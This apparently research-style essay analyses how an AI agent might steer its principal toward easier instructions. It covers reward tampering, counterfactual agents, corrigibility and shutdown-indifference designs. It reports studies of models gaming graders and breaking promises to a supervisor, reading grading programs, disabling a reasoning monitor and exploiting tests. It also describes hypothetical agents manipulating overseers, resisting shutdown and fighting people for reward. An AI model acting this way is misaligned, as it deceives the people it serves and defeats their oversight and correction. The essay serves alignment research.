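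The child's learning process can have both properties, one or neither, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the child believes | Property of the learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | uninfluenceable, and so also unriggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable |
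| The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor" | riggable |

When the child knows that the parents would give different answers, it can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. The robot that steers its principal also chooses its reward function, by how it words its question. It expects the answer "rocks" half the time with a neutral question and every time with the leading one. Armstrong and colleagues compare a riggable process to one that gives the agent an incentive for feedback tampering, in Everitt and Hutter's sense.

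Making a process unriggable doesn't always stop an agent from choosing an easier job. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

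Riggable learning can also lead an agent to choose a plan that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point under both reward functions by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that earns it 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father and becoming a doctor would earn it 1. Similarly, the steering robot uses an action to ask its leading question, so it delivers one rock when it could have delivered two. Two rocks would be better for a principal who wanted rocks and no worse for one who wanted diamonds. The robot asks anyway because it gets no reward for rocks until the principal has asked for them.

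Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents with Q-learning in a grid version of the career example. Each turn subtracted 0.1 from the score, money lay one square to the north, and a stethoscope lay one square to the south. When both parents would always say "doctor", the standard agent learned not to ask them. Without an answer, its learning process treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it could collect the banker's money and score 4.9 under the reward function it had learned, though it scored −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. This is a simulated case of an agent avoiding an instruction that would have given it less rewarding work, but the grid was small and the designers had supplied both the parents' answers and the rule for learning from them.

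### What the principal would have asked for

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a counterfactual. In their example, an agent's reward is written in an envelope. If the objective refers to the reward written there an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the objective refers to the reward that will be there in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the objective refers to what would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a note.

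A counterfactual RF agent applies this idea to updates from its user. To evaluate a plan, it goes through three steps:

1. It predicts what will happen if it follows the plan, including how the user will update the reward function.
2. It uses that prediction to work out what the reward functions would have been if it had followed the safe policy instead.
3. It scores the predicted results of the plan with those counterfactual reward functions.

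If the safe policy is to stay beside the principal and say nothing, the robot in our example predicts that the principal would still be asking for diamonds, so it scores the steering plan at zero, whatever the leading question gets the principal to say. It also gains nothing by staying out of earshot to avoid a new request, because a request the principal would have made under the safe policy counts even if the robot doesn't hear it.

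Everitt and colleagues claim that, under the assumptions they make for TI-considering agents, the only instrumental goal a counterfactual RF agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Unlike in direct learning, the designers don't have to specify how the user's wishes produce answers. The agent can learn to estimate what the user would have said, provided that whatever produces the user's updates is stable and works the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. This condition could be hard for a person to meet, since they may react differently to a robot standing silently nearby than to one moving rocks.

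In the career grid, Armstrong and colleagues used a safe policy of going straight to the mother. When both parents would say "doctor", the counterfactual agent went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the mother would always say "banker" and the father "doctor", it went directly to the money and scored 9.9. The standard agent scored 9.5 because it had to walk to the mother and ask her a question whose answer it could already predict.

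When each parent's answer was random, the standard agent asked the father, who was closer, and had an expected score of 5.2. The counterfactual agent made the longer trip to the mother and had an expected score of 5.0. Judged by the mother's answer, the standard agent's true expected score was only 2.45. Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that the counterfactual process gave the correct reward function, so the experiment shows how far the standard agent departs from the reference they chose, but not whether the mother was the right parent to ask.

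#### Ignoring a real change of mind

A counterfactual agent may ignore an update that the principal wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Suppose the principal asks for rocks, sees the first delivery, realizes that rocks won't do the job, and tells the robot to bring diamonds instead. Under the safe policy, the robot would have delivered nothing, so the principal would have had no reason to change the request. The robot therefore keeps bringing rocks, even if it understands the new instruction.

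People often change their instructions because of something an assistant has done, so this weakness could affect a lot of ordinary work. It also affects honest advice, because a request that follows a truthful warning counts only if the safe policy includes such warnings.

#### Combining the remedies

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that uninfluenceable learning conflicts with human control. They write that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent or a principal.

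Everitt and colleagues suggest using uninfluenceable learning to interpret what the user says, while making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. The agent would then treat instructions as evidence and plan ahead for different answers, but it would have no reason to stop its principal from changing how it learns. If it started dismissing sincere requests, the principal could replace the learning process with one that always returned the current reward function, which would turn the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring one. In 2019, they also suggested running several kinds of agents together and letting them vote on actions or veto one another's proposals.

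The first combination still has a form of the weakness of TI-ignoring agents. The robot has a reason to listen for instructions because it learns from them what the principal wants, but it has no reason to maintain the switch or channel the principal would use to replace its learning process. The principal would need that channel most when the robot had stopped learning properly from instructions.

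## Assumptions of the taxonomy that instruction-following breaks

Everitt and colleagues list most of the assumptions behind their remedies. These assumptions suit a robot whose reward function is a program on a nearby computer. Several fail when the reward function comes from a person giving instructions, so some of the remedies fail too.

### A task that never changes

Everitt and colleagues write in their conclusion that they focused on agents learning "a fixed, intended task". The intended reward parameter, Θ\*, therefore has no time index, and the model cannot represent a principal who changes their mind.

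Suppose the principal asks for diamonds on ten mornings and for rocks on the eleventh, and each request has a 90% chance of matching what they want. A direct learning agent that starts out considering both wishes equally likely, and assumes the wish never changes, will put the odds at 9⁹ to 1, or about 387 million to one, that the principal still wants diamonds and misspoke. If the agent instead allows a 10% chance that the wish changes from one morning to the next, then after ten requests for diamonds it gives an 11% chance that the principal will want rocks on the eleventh morning. The request for rocks raises this to 53%.

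Allowing for changes of mind makes the agent much better at following sincere ones. It also makes people easier to steer if the designers assume that they answer leading questions as reliably as neutral ones, because one induced request for rocks then outweighs ten sincere requests for diamonds.

Carroll and colleagues list the approach of Everitt and colleagues as similar to their "initial reward" objective, which scores everything by what the person wanted at the start. They give the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns a model of his preferences and then trains to satisfy that model over long conversations. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy thought patterns when the chatbot learns his preferences, it will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. In a variant of the Bob example, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he likes.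 If he later happens to recover, the AI's best policy is to convert him again.

The comparison is loose for current-RF agents because they adopt each new instruction when it arrives. It fits better when they plan, since they score the whole future by what the principal wants now.

### Instructions that create the task

Everitt and colleagues treat an instruction as evidence of a preference the principal already has. This fits a principal who wants diamonds and asks for them, but an instruction can also settle a choice that the principal's existing preferences leave open. If two rocks are equally good and the principal asks for the left one, bringing the other is disobedient, though it would have been fine before the instruction.

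Armstrong and colleagues prove that some learning processes can't consist of finding out facts. In one version of their career example, each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, so in one possible world the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". Let *x* be the probability that banking is the right career in that world.

1. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", two worlds remain equally likely: this one, and the one in which both parents would say "banker". The child is now certain that banking is right, so it must be right in both worlds, and *x* = 1.
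2. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning makes medicine right in every remaining world, including this one, and *x* = 0.

No value of *x* satisfies both, so the answer makes the career right, and the child can't be discovering which one was right all along. A principal who would say "left" before lunch and "right" after lunch is in the same position.

Armstrong and colleagues also show that an unriggable process like this one has an equivalent that discovers facts, if we allow strange enough facts. Suppose the true reward function is 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's when both parents would say "banker", and half of each when they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", these two possibilities are equally likely, and their average is exactly the banker's reward function. An agent that learned this way would behave just like the original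 child. But no parent wants 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's, so although the two processes are mathematically equivalent, the second doesn't identify what anyone wants.

A leading question such as "The left one?" destroys information about which rock the principal prefers, unless they have no preference. In that case, the intended reward is the same whichever rock the robot brings. The robot may still have taken away the principal's chance to decide, but a model that treats instructions only as evidence doesn't represent that loss.

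Orders give permission as well as information. Armstrong and colleagues call it pathological when their standard agent walks over to ask the mother, even though it already knows she will say "banker". The agent learns nothing from the trip, but people may want an assistant to wait for their word before it spends their savings, even when it can predict what they will say. A counterfactual agent would act without asking, on an order that nobody gave.

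Requiring a real order protects the principal's right to decide, but it also gives the agent something to gain by inducing one.

### Instructions that other people hear

Everitt and colleagues assume privacy for both current-RF agents and direct learning, meaning that the reward function or user data may affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Spoken words often violate this assumption because other people hear them and act on them, whereas a computer file can satisfy it.

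Suppose the principal wants diamonds and has said so, and the robot has two actions left. A colleague digging in the same spot is in the robot's way. If the principal says "rocks", the colleague will leave for the quarry, and the robot's chance of finding a diamond will rise from 0.25 to 0.75. The robot can search twice, or ask a leading question and then search once.

| Agent | Score for searching twice | Score for the leading question | What happens |
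|---|---|---|---|
| Direct learning, knows the wish | 0.5 | 0.75 | asks the question, then looks for a diamond |
| TI-ignoring | 0.5 | 0.75 | asks the question, then fetches a rock |
| TI-considering | 0.5 | 0 | searches twice |

The direct learner induces a request because the request clears the field, but it won't carry the request out. The TI-ignoring agent plans to do the same, but it adopts the new instruction once the principal has said "rocks", so the principal gets no diamond. The TI-considering agent foresees that switch and avoids it. Privacy is therefore an important condition for the TI-ignoring design.

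Neither agent that asks the question is looking for easy work, so this is feedback tampering without steering. An agent might even try to get a harder instruction, because instructions often come with resources, such as a budget or a key. For example, a robot that wants the key to a mine could suggest that the principal order a survey of the whole mine. *Corrigibility Transformation* similarly notes that an agent might want to accept an update that changes its capabilities along with its goal.

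Instructions can also give the agent information about the world, which Everitt and colleagues assume user data doesn't do. For example, "bring the diamonds from the north cave" reveals that the north cave has diamonds. A direct learner then has a reason to get its principal to talk even when it already knows what they want. This is usually harmless, but Everitt and colleagues' claim that the agent seeks only information about the intended reward function no longer holds.

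### Obedience and the state of the world

Everitt and colleagues also assume that rewards for current-RF agents depend only on the state of the world. Obedience doesn't easily fit this assumption, because whether delivering a rock at noon is obedient depends on what the principal has asked for by then.

Designers can satisfy the assumption by counting the principal's latest request as part of the state. They can then give the robot either of these objectives:

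- "Deliver diamonds", which they replace with "deliver rocks" if the principal asks for rocks.
- "Deliver whatever the principal last asked for", which they never need to replace.

The objectives "deliver diamonds" and "deliver whatever the principal last asked for" produce the same rewards at every step, but a current-RF agent plans differently under them. With two actions left, it scores obeying at 0.5 under both objectives, but it scores the steering plan at 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't stop the agent from preferring to steer if that function already rewards satisfying future requests.

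The general objective also changes the classification of steering. A leading question no longer changes the reward function, and the function still receives accurate information because the principal did say "rocks". Under the formal definitions, steering would be gaming, since the robot exploits an objective that the designers wrote too loosely. Steering is feedback tampering only if the instruction trains or updates the reward function.

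A language model in ordinary use is closer to the general objective, because instructions enter as input text and don't change its weights. In that case, calling steering "feedback tampering" is partly an analogy, but it still leads to the right repair, which is to ask the principal again in neutral terms.

A reward that depends only on the state can also fail to capture the manipulation itself. In the 2024 post *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Rubi Hudson suggested that designers could include a preference against manipulation in an AI's ranking of outcomes. A commenter asked how anyone could tell from the physical universe in 100 years whether a person had been manipulated in 2032. Hudson replied that designers could favour actions with small, reversible effects in the short term, but acknowledged that researchers don't yet have the right tools for this.

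Everitt and colleagues offer another option, a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations. They introduce it for RF-input tampering, but say that designers can combine it with their other remedies. Such a function could give no reward for rocks that followed a leading question, though someone would still have to specify which questions are leading.

Direct learning relies on a similar assumption, that rewards don't depend on what the user said. But people sometimes care about being obeyed for its own sake. A customer who ordered rocks may be annoyed to receive diamonds, even if diamonds would have been more useful. If an accurate account of the principal's wishes includes this, the question can again affect the reward by changing the instruction (question → instruction → reward). The account would presumably also include a wish not to be steered, and the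 agent's behaviour would depend on which wish counted for more.

### Systems that may not be pursuing reward

Everitt and colleagues model online learning, in which the agent receives rewards while it works. They expect many of their results to carry over to training on stored data, but leave the details for later. They also set aside the possibility that a trained model has an objective of its own. A language model in ordinary use typically receives no reward, so it has no observed reward to increase, and their definition of an instrumental goal doesn't apply as written.

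The model may not have been aiming at reward during training either. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to determine which behaviour to strengthen. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of it. For example, one game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept Turner's point but find that some language models do pursue reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to help its user when the grader rewards what the user wants, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs.

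Researchers took snapshots of o3, an older OpenAI model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

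| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend when the documents disagreed about neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders. When the researchers deliberately trained models to please the grader, users or company leaders, the method also correctly identified which of these each model was trained to please.

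Other evidence supports this. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that some snapshots from the o3 run often searched for and read the program that graded them. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the corresponding representation in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

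Turner's argument therefore holds as a claim about what is possible, but not about trained models in general. However, the evidence doesn't establish that reward is the main aim of any model in ordinary use. The o3 experiments used snapshots without safety training and mostly tested coding, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation.

#### What reward-seeking implies for steering

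A reward-seeking model has a reason to steer the user only if it believes its score depends on what the user ends up asking for. In a coding exercise with fixed tests, talking the user into an easier request wouldn't change the tests, so the model might do better to ignore the user. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as a clear example, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data showing that the grader rewarded even ones. The late snapshot disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

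A model that had learned to value satisfied instructions for their own sake would be more likely to steer users toward easier requests. It would gain from them even if nobody was grading it, so Yudkowsky's forecast would apply to it directly.

Steering could also be a habit. If leading questions earned higher scores during training, a model might keep asking them in similar conversations without representing reward at all. Carroll and colleagues see a related risk in training on ratings that people give after reading an answer, which may teach a model to get higher ratings by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

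If reward is the motive, developers could try what Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes, which is to give an AI most of the reward it wants as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers' control, plus a small bonus for good work. Suppose the robot gets a base reward of 1, plus 0.1 for each item it delivers as instructed, but loses everything if someone catches it steering. With two actions left, it expects 1.05 from obeying and 1.1 × (1 − *c*) from steering, where *c* is the chance of getting caught. Obeying therefore has the higher expected reward once *c* exceeds 4.5%. Without the base reward, *c* would have to exceed 50%.

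This wouldn't help with a model that steers out of habit or cares about satisfying instructions. Redwood Research also acknowledges that a satisfied AI might try less hard, and that it is difficult to find out what an AI wants. When the post's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, and the author wasn't sure how far to believe it.

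### Whether "don't manipulate me" is enough

Seth Herd, who advocates building AGI that follows instructions, argued in the comments on *Simplifying Corrigibility* that a principal can deal with much of this problem by giving the right instruction. Someone who wants an AGI to work for world peace, he wrote, can give it that goal directly, or can give it the goal of doing what they say and then tell it to pursue world peace. In the second case, the AGI's goal is a pointer to what the principal wants, so the AGI adapts when the principal's wishes change.

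Hudson replied that an optimizer would still have an incentive to manipulate what the pointer points at. Herd didn't see why it would push in any particular direction. An agent that does whatever its principal currently wants would also respect its principal's wish not to be manipulated. The principal could simply say "most importantly, don't manipulate me", and ask the AGI what it takes manipulation to mean.

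Hudson thought this assumed the hard part was already done. Designers will probably specify the goal imperfectly at first, and "instruction-following" leaves a lot open. He asked what would stop an AGI from trying to get "trillions of easy to follow instructions every second", or from giving itself an instruction to ignore all later ones. Herd answered that the AGI wouldn't be on the list of people allowed to instruct it. Hudson didn't think a list would be much of an obstacle. He added that if a model ranks earlier instructions above later ones, a later instruction can't correct the ranking.

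Herd and Hudson are partly talking about different agents. The table applies their arguments to the objectives discussed earlier and adds an agent that ranks its instructions by age.

| What the agent maximizes | Effect of "don't manipulate me" | Which of Hudson's objections applies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of the instruction in force at each step | deters steering only if the penalty is large enough, and a later instruction may cancel it | manipulating what the pointer points at |
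| Satisfaction of the instruction in force now | counts fully in planning once the agent has heard it | resistance to later instructions, if the agent is TI-considering |
| The wish behind the instructions | useful as a reminder | an imperfectly specified goal |
| What the principal would have asked for under a safe policy | counts if the principal would have said it anyway | an imperfectly specified goal |
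| The number of satisfied instructions | counts as one instruction among many | trillions of easy instructions |
| Satisfaction of older instructions before newer ones | binding if it comes first, weak if it comes later | a ranking that nobody can correct |

Herd's argument works best for an agent that pursues the principal's actual wish. Such an agent would have a reason not to manipulate its principal even before they mentioned it, provided it understood them well enough. It is much weaker for an agent that only wants to satisfy whatever instruction is in force. Suppose the robot loses *w* for breaking the ban once. With *n* actions left, and success rates of *p* for the wanted task and *q* for the easy one, steering is still worthwhile unless

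*w* ≥ (*n* − 1)*q* − *np*

For rocks and diamonds, *w* must be at least 0.5 with two actions left, 6.5 with ten, and 74 with a hundred, so a penalty that works for a short task may be far too small for a long one. The robot might also persuade its principal to lift the ban. Designers could prevent that by making the penalty a permanent part of the objective, but then it would no longer be an instruction.

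An agent that counts satisfied instructions has even less reason to obey the ban. Breaking it lowers the count by one, and satisfying two extra easy instructions more than makes up for that. A list of authorized principals doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent can get easy instructions from someone on the list.

The agent also needs a rule for conflicts between older and newer instructions. If newer instructions take priority, an induced instruction can override a ban on manipulation. Giving older ones priority protects a ban that comes first, but also protects any mistake in its wording. Herd's current idea is to prioritize present and future instructions and follow past ones where they don't conflict. The ban would need to be an exception to that rule, and the principal would need some way to revise the ban without giving the agent a reason to induce the revision.

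Herd conceded that he hadn't fully worked out how an AGI should rank old instructions against new ones. He also said that the AGI ideally wouldn't maximize anything, in which case the calculations above would be a poor guide to its behaviour. He expects AGI to develop slowly enough for its principals to question it, test it and redesign it before it can escape their control. Hudson agreed that a system that follows instructions well enough could help people fix its remaining faults, but the two disagreed about how close to correct the system has to be at the start. Hudson thinks that many goals that look like instruction-following would lead an AGI to lie if asked whether it was waiting to seize power.

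## Shutdown and correction as instructions the agent could influence

Orders to stop or to accept a new goal are also instructions. Research on corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers, deals mainly with these two orders. Everitt and colleagues focus on the reward function that an instruction produces, whereas corrigibility researchers treat the instruction itself as the thing an agent shouldn't try to control. If their remedies work for orders to stop, they might also work for task instructions such as "bring diamonds".

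### What corrigibility covers

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, it must meet four criteria:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
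4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

A robot that asks its principal a leading question violates only the second criterion. It might still stop on request, repair its own stop button, and build only helpers that people can turn off.

Soares and colleagues doubt that adding a penalty for manipulation would secure the second criterion. An agent that gains by misleading people would have a reason to search for kinds of influence that the penalty doesn't cover. For example, a robot that loses points for leading questions could instead mention how long the last diamond took. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to mislead people. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

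In 2019, Everitt and colleagues adapted three of the four criteria and moved the ban on manipulation elsewhere. They call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to preserve the user's ability to make updates, and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user may later object to. Suppose an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, and can predict that the user will want only a million diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if its objective will never change, starts the process anyway. It is weakly but not strongly corrigible.

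Everitt and colleagues consider deceit less directly related to correcting a system, and more naturally a form of reward tampering. On their definitions, a robot that steers people toward giving it easy instructions could therefore still be strongly corrigible, because it doesn't resist new orders and even seeks them out.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put the influence back into the model. Their running example is a chatbot that developers have trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. It could shape the conversation so that the person doesn't ask it to stop, or it could open a new chat window after they do. The model contains this path:

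first decision (D₁) → human's request (H) → second decision (D₂) → shutdown (S) → human's utility (U)

H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means the system and any agents it created have shut down. The chatbot can manipulate the person through the first arrow and disobey them at the second decision. The robot's leading question has the same structure.

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

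- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that we set the request to "shut down" from outside the model, so the condition also covers requests that the person would never actually make.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | *k*] < E[U*ₛ₌₀* | *k*], then H = 0. Here *k* is what the person knows, and U*ₛ₌₀* is their utility if the system shuts down. The person must request shutdown whenever their information favours it, and the agent must ensure that they do.
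- **Caution:** E[U*ₛ₌₀*] ≥ 0, where 0 is a neutral level of utility. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

They prove that such an agent is beneficial, meaning that the person's expected utility is at least 0. When the person's information favours shutdown, vigilance and obedience guarantee that the agent shuts down. Otherwise, the person expects to do at least as well as under shutdown. The person's overall expected utility is therefore at least E[U*ₛ₌₀*], which caution keeps at 0 or above.

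The guarantee compares the agent only with an agent that has shut down. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable agent may influence a person's mood, their preferences or "the instructions they give about things other than shutdown", as long as it does enough good to make up for this influence. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

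Steering can pass the same test. Suppose a diamond is worth 1 to the principal, a rock is worth 0.1, and shutting the robot down is worth 0. With two actions left, the obedient plan is worth 0.5 and the steering plan 0.1. Even a principal who knows exactly what the robot is doing has no need to request shutdown, because 0.1 is more than 0. The robot can therefore meet all three conditions while reducing the principal's expected value by four-fifths.

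Carey and Everitt think that solving the shutdown problem is likely to be key to the general problem of getting a system to follow arbitrary instructions, since a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. Shutdown is less helpful for steering if the principal wants the system to keep working.

We could extend vigilance to cover tasks by requiring the principal to ask for whatever is best given what they know. The leading question would then violate the condition, because the principal knows about diamonds and asks for rocks anyway. But a robot that hid the diamonds would satisfy it, since rocks would be the best request for a principal who didn't know about diamonds. The condition would therefore also need to cover what the principal knows.

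It would also be hard to check. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes a task reward subject to their three conditions, but two of these, vigilance and caution, refer to the person's true utility function. Designers who had that function could build an agent to maximize it instead. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating vigilance with existing methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or using interpretability tools to detect lying.

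### Making shutdown neither good nor bad

A different approach is to make the agent indifferent to which order it gets. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at any sign of defection. The threat doesn't prevent misbehaviour, because the AI can defect by first taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the AI is indifferent to being destroyed, it has no such reason to interfere with them.

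*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how precise the balance has to be. A simulated agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The public will eventually decide against petrol cars and press a button, after which the agent loses 2 for each new petrol car. At each step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby to change when people press the button.

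The agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2, to lobby, but each step of delay is worth an extra 10, so it lobbies for delay. At the highest level of influence Holtman tested, lobbying on one step in five was enough to delay the button press for the factory's whole life.

Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the button press. At exactly 2 per car, the agent stopped lobbying. Above 2, it lobbied for people to press the button sooner. This is close to steering, because the agent tries to bring about an order that it gets more reward for following. If people choose the new reward only when they press the button, the agent also has a reason to lobby them about that choice.

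#### Utility indifference

The solution is to have the agent compute the balance itself. In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent takes an action *a*₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and takes a second action. It has a normal utility function U*ₙ* and a shutdown utility function U*ₛ*, which it combines as follows:

- if nobody presses the button: U = U*ₙ*
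- if somebody presses it: U = U*ₛ* + *f*(*a*₁)

where *f*(*a*₁) = E[U*ₙ* | not pressed; *a*₁] − E[U*ₛ* | pressed; *a*₁].

The first term of *f* adds the normal utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Each first action is therefore worth E[U*ₙ* | not pressed; *a*₁], whether or not a press follows. As a result, the agent won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

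Soares and colleagues find two serious faults in this design. The first is that the agent won't give up anything to preserve its ability to shut down. For example, if it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept any inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the shutdown button.

The second is that the agent gains by "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, then an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. The agent values every plan as if the button will stay unpressed, so it values this one at 10.

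Holtman's factory agent also computes its own balancing term. Holtman proves that the design meets all the formal requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button, including the one about successor agents. In later work, Holtman described an agent that met those requirements but was still less corrigible than people would ideally like.

#### Causal indifference

Causal indifference changes how the agent thinks about the button. With R*ₙ* as its normal reward and R*ₛ* as a reward for shutting down, the agent maximizes

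E[R*ₙ* | do(H = 1)] + E[R*ₛ* | do(H = 0)]

H = 1 means the person lets the agent continue. The agent plans for both requests as though someone outside the model had chosen them, so it ignores its own influence on which one it receives. Because it also plans for shutdown, it has a reason to avoid creating helpers that won't stop.

Indifference removes one motive for influencing a request, but it gives the agent no reason to keep people well informed, and the agent may still influence the request as a by-product of pursuing something else. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which manipulating the overseer also happens to increase the agent's normal reward. Agents with either kind of indifference manipulate the overseer in this case, and the person's expected utility is −1/4.

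Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, argues that an agent that imagines someone setting the button from outside has "weird beliefs" about how the button relates to people's intentions, because it ignores most of what is likely to happen. It may plan for a world in which people try to press the button, fail, and resort to bombs. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs in that situation, but thinks this fix is brittle and unrealistic.

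### Sending new goals through a terminal

People usually want to correct an agent without turning it off. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives an agent an input terminal through which its owners can send improved reward functions. They might start with a function that counts smiling people, discover a loophole, and replace it with one that counts only smiling people who aren't on smile-inducing drugs.

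Holtman's "factual" planner predicts the terminal's signal as accurately as it can and earns

R*ₜ* = *iₜ*(*xₜ*, *xₜ₊₁*)

where *iₜ* is the reward function arriving from the terminal at time *t*, and *x* is the rest of the environment. Suppose that *i*₀ counts new paperclips. The agent can make ten paperclips, or it can use its first step to enter a function that pays 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per step whatever happens. It chooses the second option. If people stand in the way, even a 1% chance of beating them is enough to make a fight worthwhile.

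The "counterfactual" planner works much like a TI-ignoring agent. It plans for an imagined world in which *i*₀ determines every future reward, so entering the enormous function brings no extra reward and the agent makes paperclips. Holtman draws the imagined world and the real one as separate diagrams, which makes their differences easier to see.

The planner is indifferent only to the signal, but the terminal is made of metal, which an agent that makes paperclips could use. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and providing a steady supply of scrap metal closer by.

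In some of Holtman's simulations, the people in the imagined world attack the agent because their input terminal doesn't work, and this affects what the real agent does. An agent's goals can also give it indirect reasons to control its overseers. For example, an agent that plans to threaten people into making paperclips would do better if it first blocked their access to the stop button, even if its planning model ignores the button's effect on the agent.

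### Paying a bonus for accepting updates

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, which pays the agent a small bonus δ for accepting updates, sets the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at

R*꜀*(*s*, *aᵢ*) = Q(*s*, *a*₀) + δ × [*i* = 1]

The subscript *i* is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them, and the bracket equals 1 only when the agent accepts. Q(*s*, *a*₀) is the long-term reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took the action and rejected updates.

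An agent that can refuse updates without penalty has no reason to try to prevent them. Hudson proves that the transformed agent can act optimally under the original goal until an update arrives, so it loses no performance.

In one experiment, agents had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. After 64 training runs for each method, 89% of the transformed agents accepted shutdown in the basic version of the task. No other method reached 10%, including a standard agent and one that received a large reward for shutting down.

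Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected such a plan. When their goal was simply to pass and they knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs. With the transformed goal, they did so in 1%. They still exploited the tests about as often, in 92% of runs with the transformed goal compared with 87% before.

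### Whether a task instruction counts as a correction

All these designs protect a particular order or channel. Whether they prevent steering depends on whether the principal's everyday requests go through that channel.

Suppose the principal has asked for diamonds and the robot has two actions left. If the robot's standing goal is "deliver whatever the principal last asked for", new requests bypass the protected channel. If its goal is "deliver diamonds" and each new request counts as a correction, new requests go through that channel. The table shows how each design scores two possible first actions, searching for a diamond and asking a leading question, if the leading question almost always works.

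| Design | Standing goal: search | Standing goal: leading question | Requests as corrections: search | Requests as corrections: leading question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual planner | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Utility indifference | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Causal indifference | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Counterfactual planner | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Corrigibility transformation | 0.5 + δ | 1 + δ | 0.5 + δ | 0.25 + δ |

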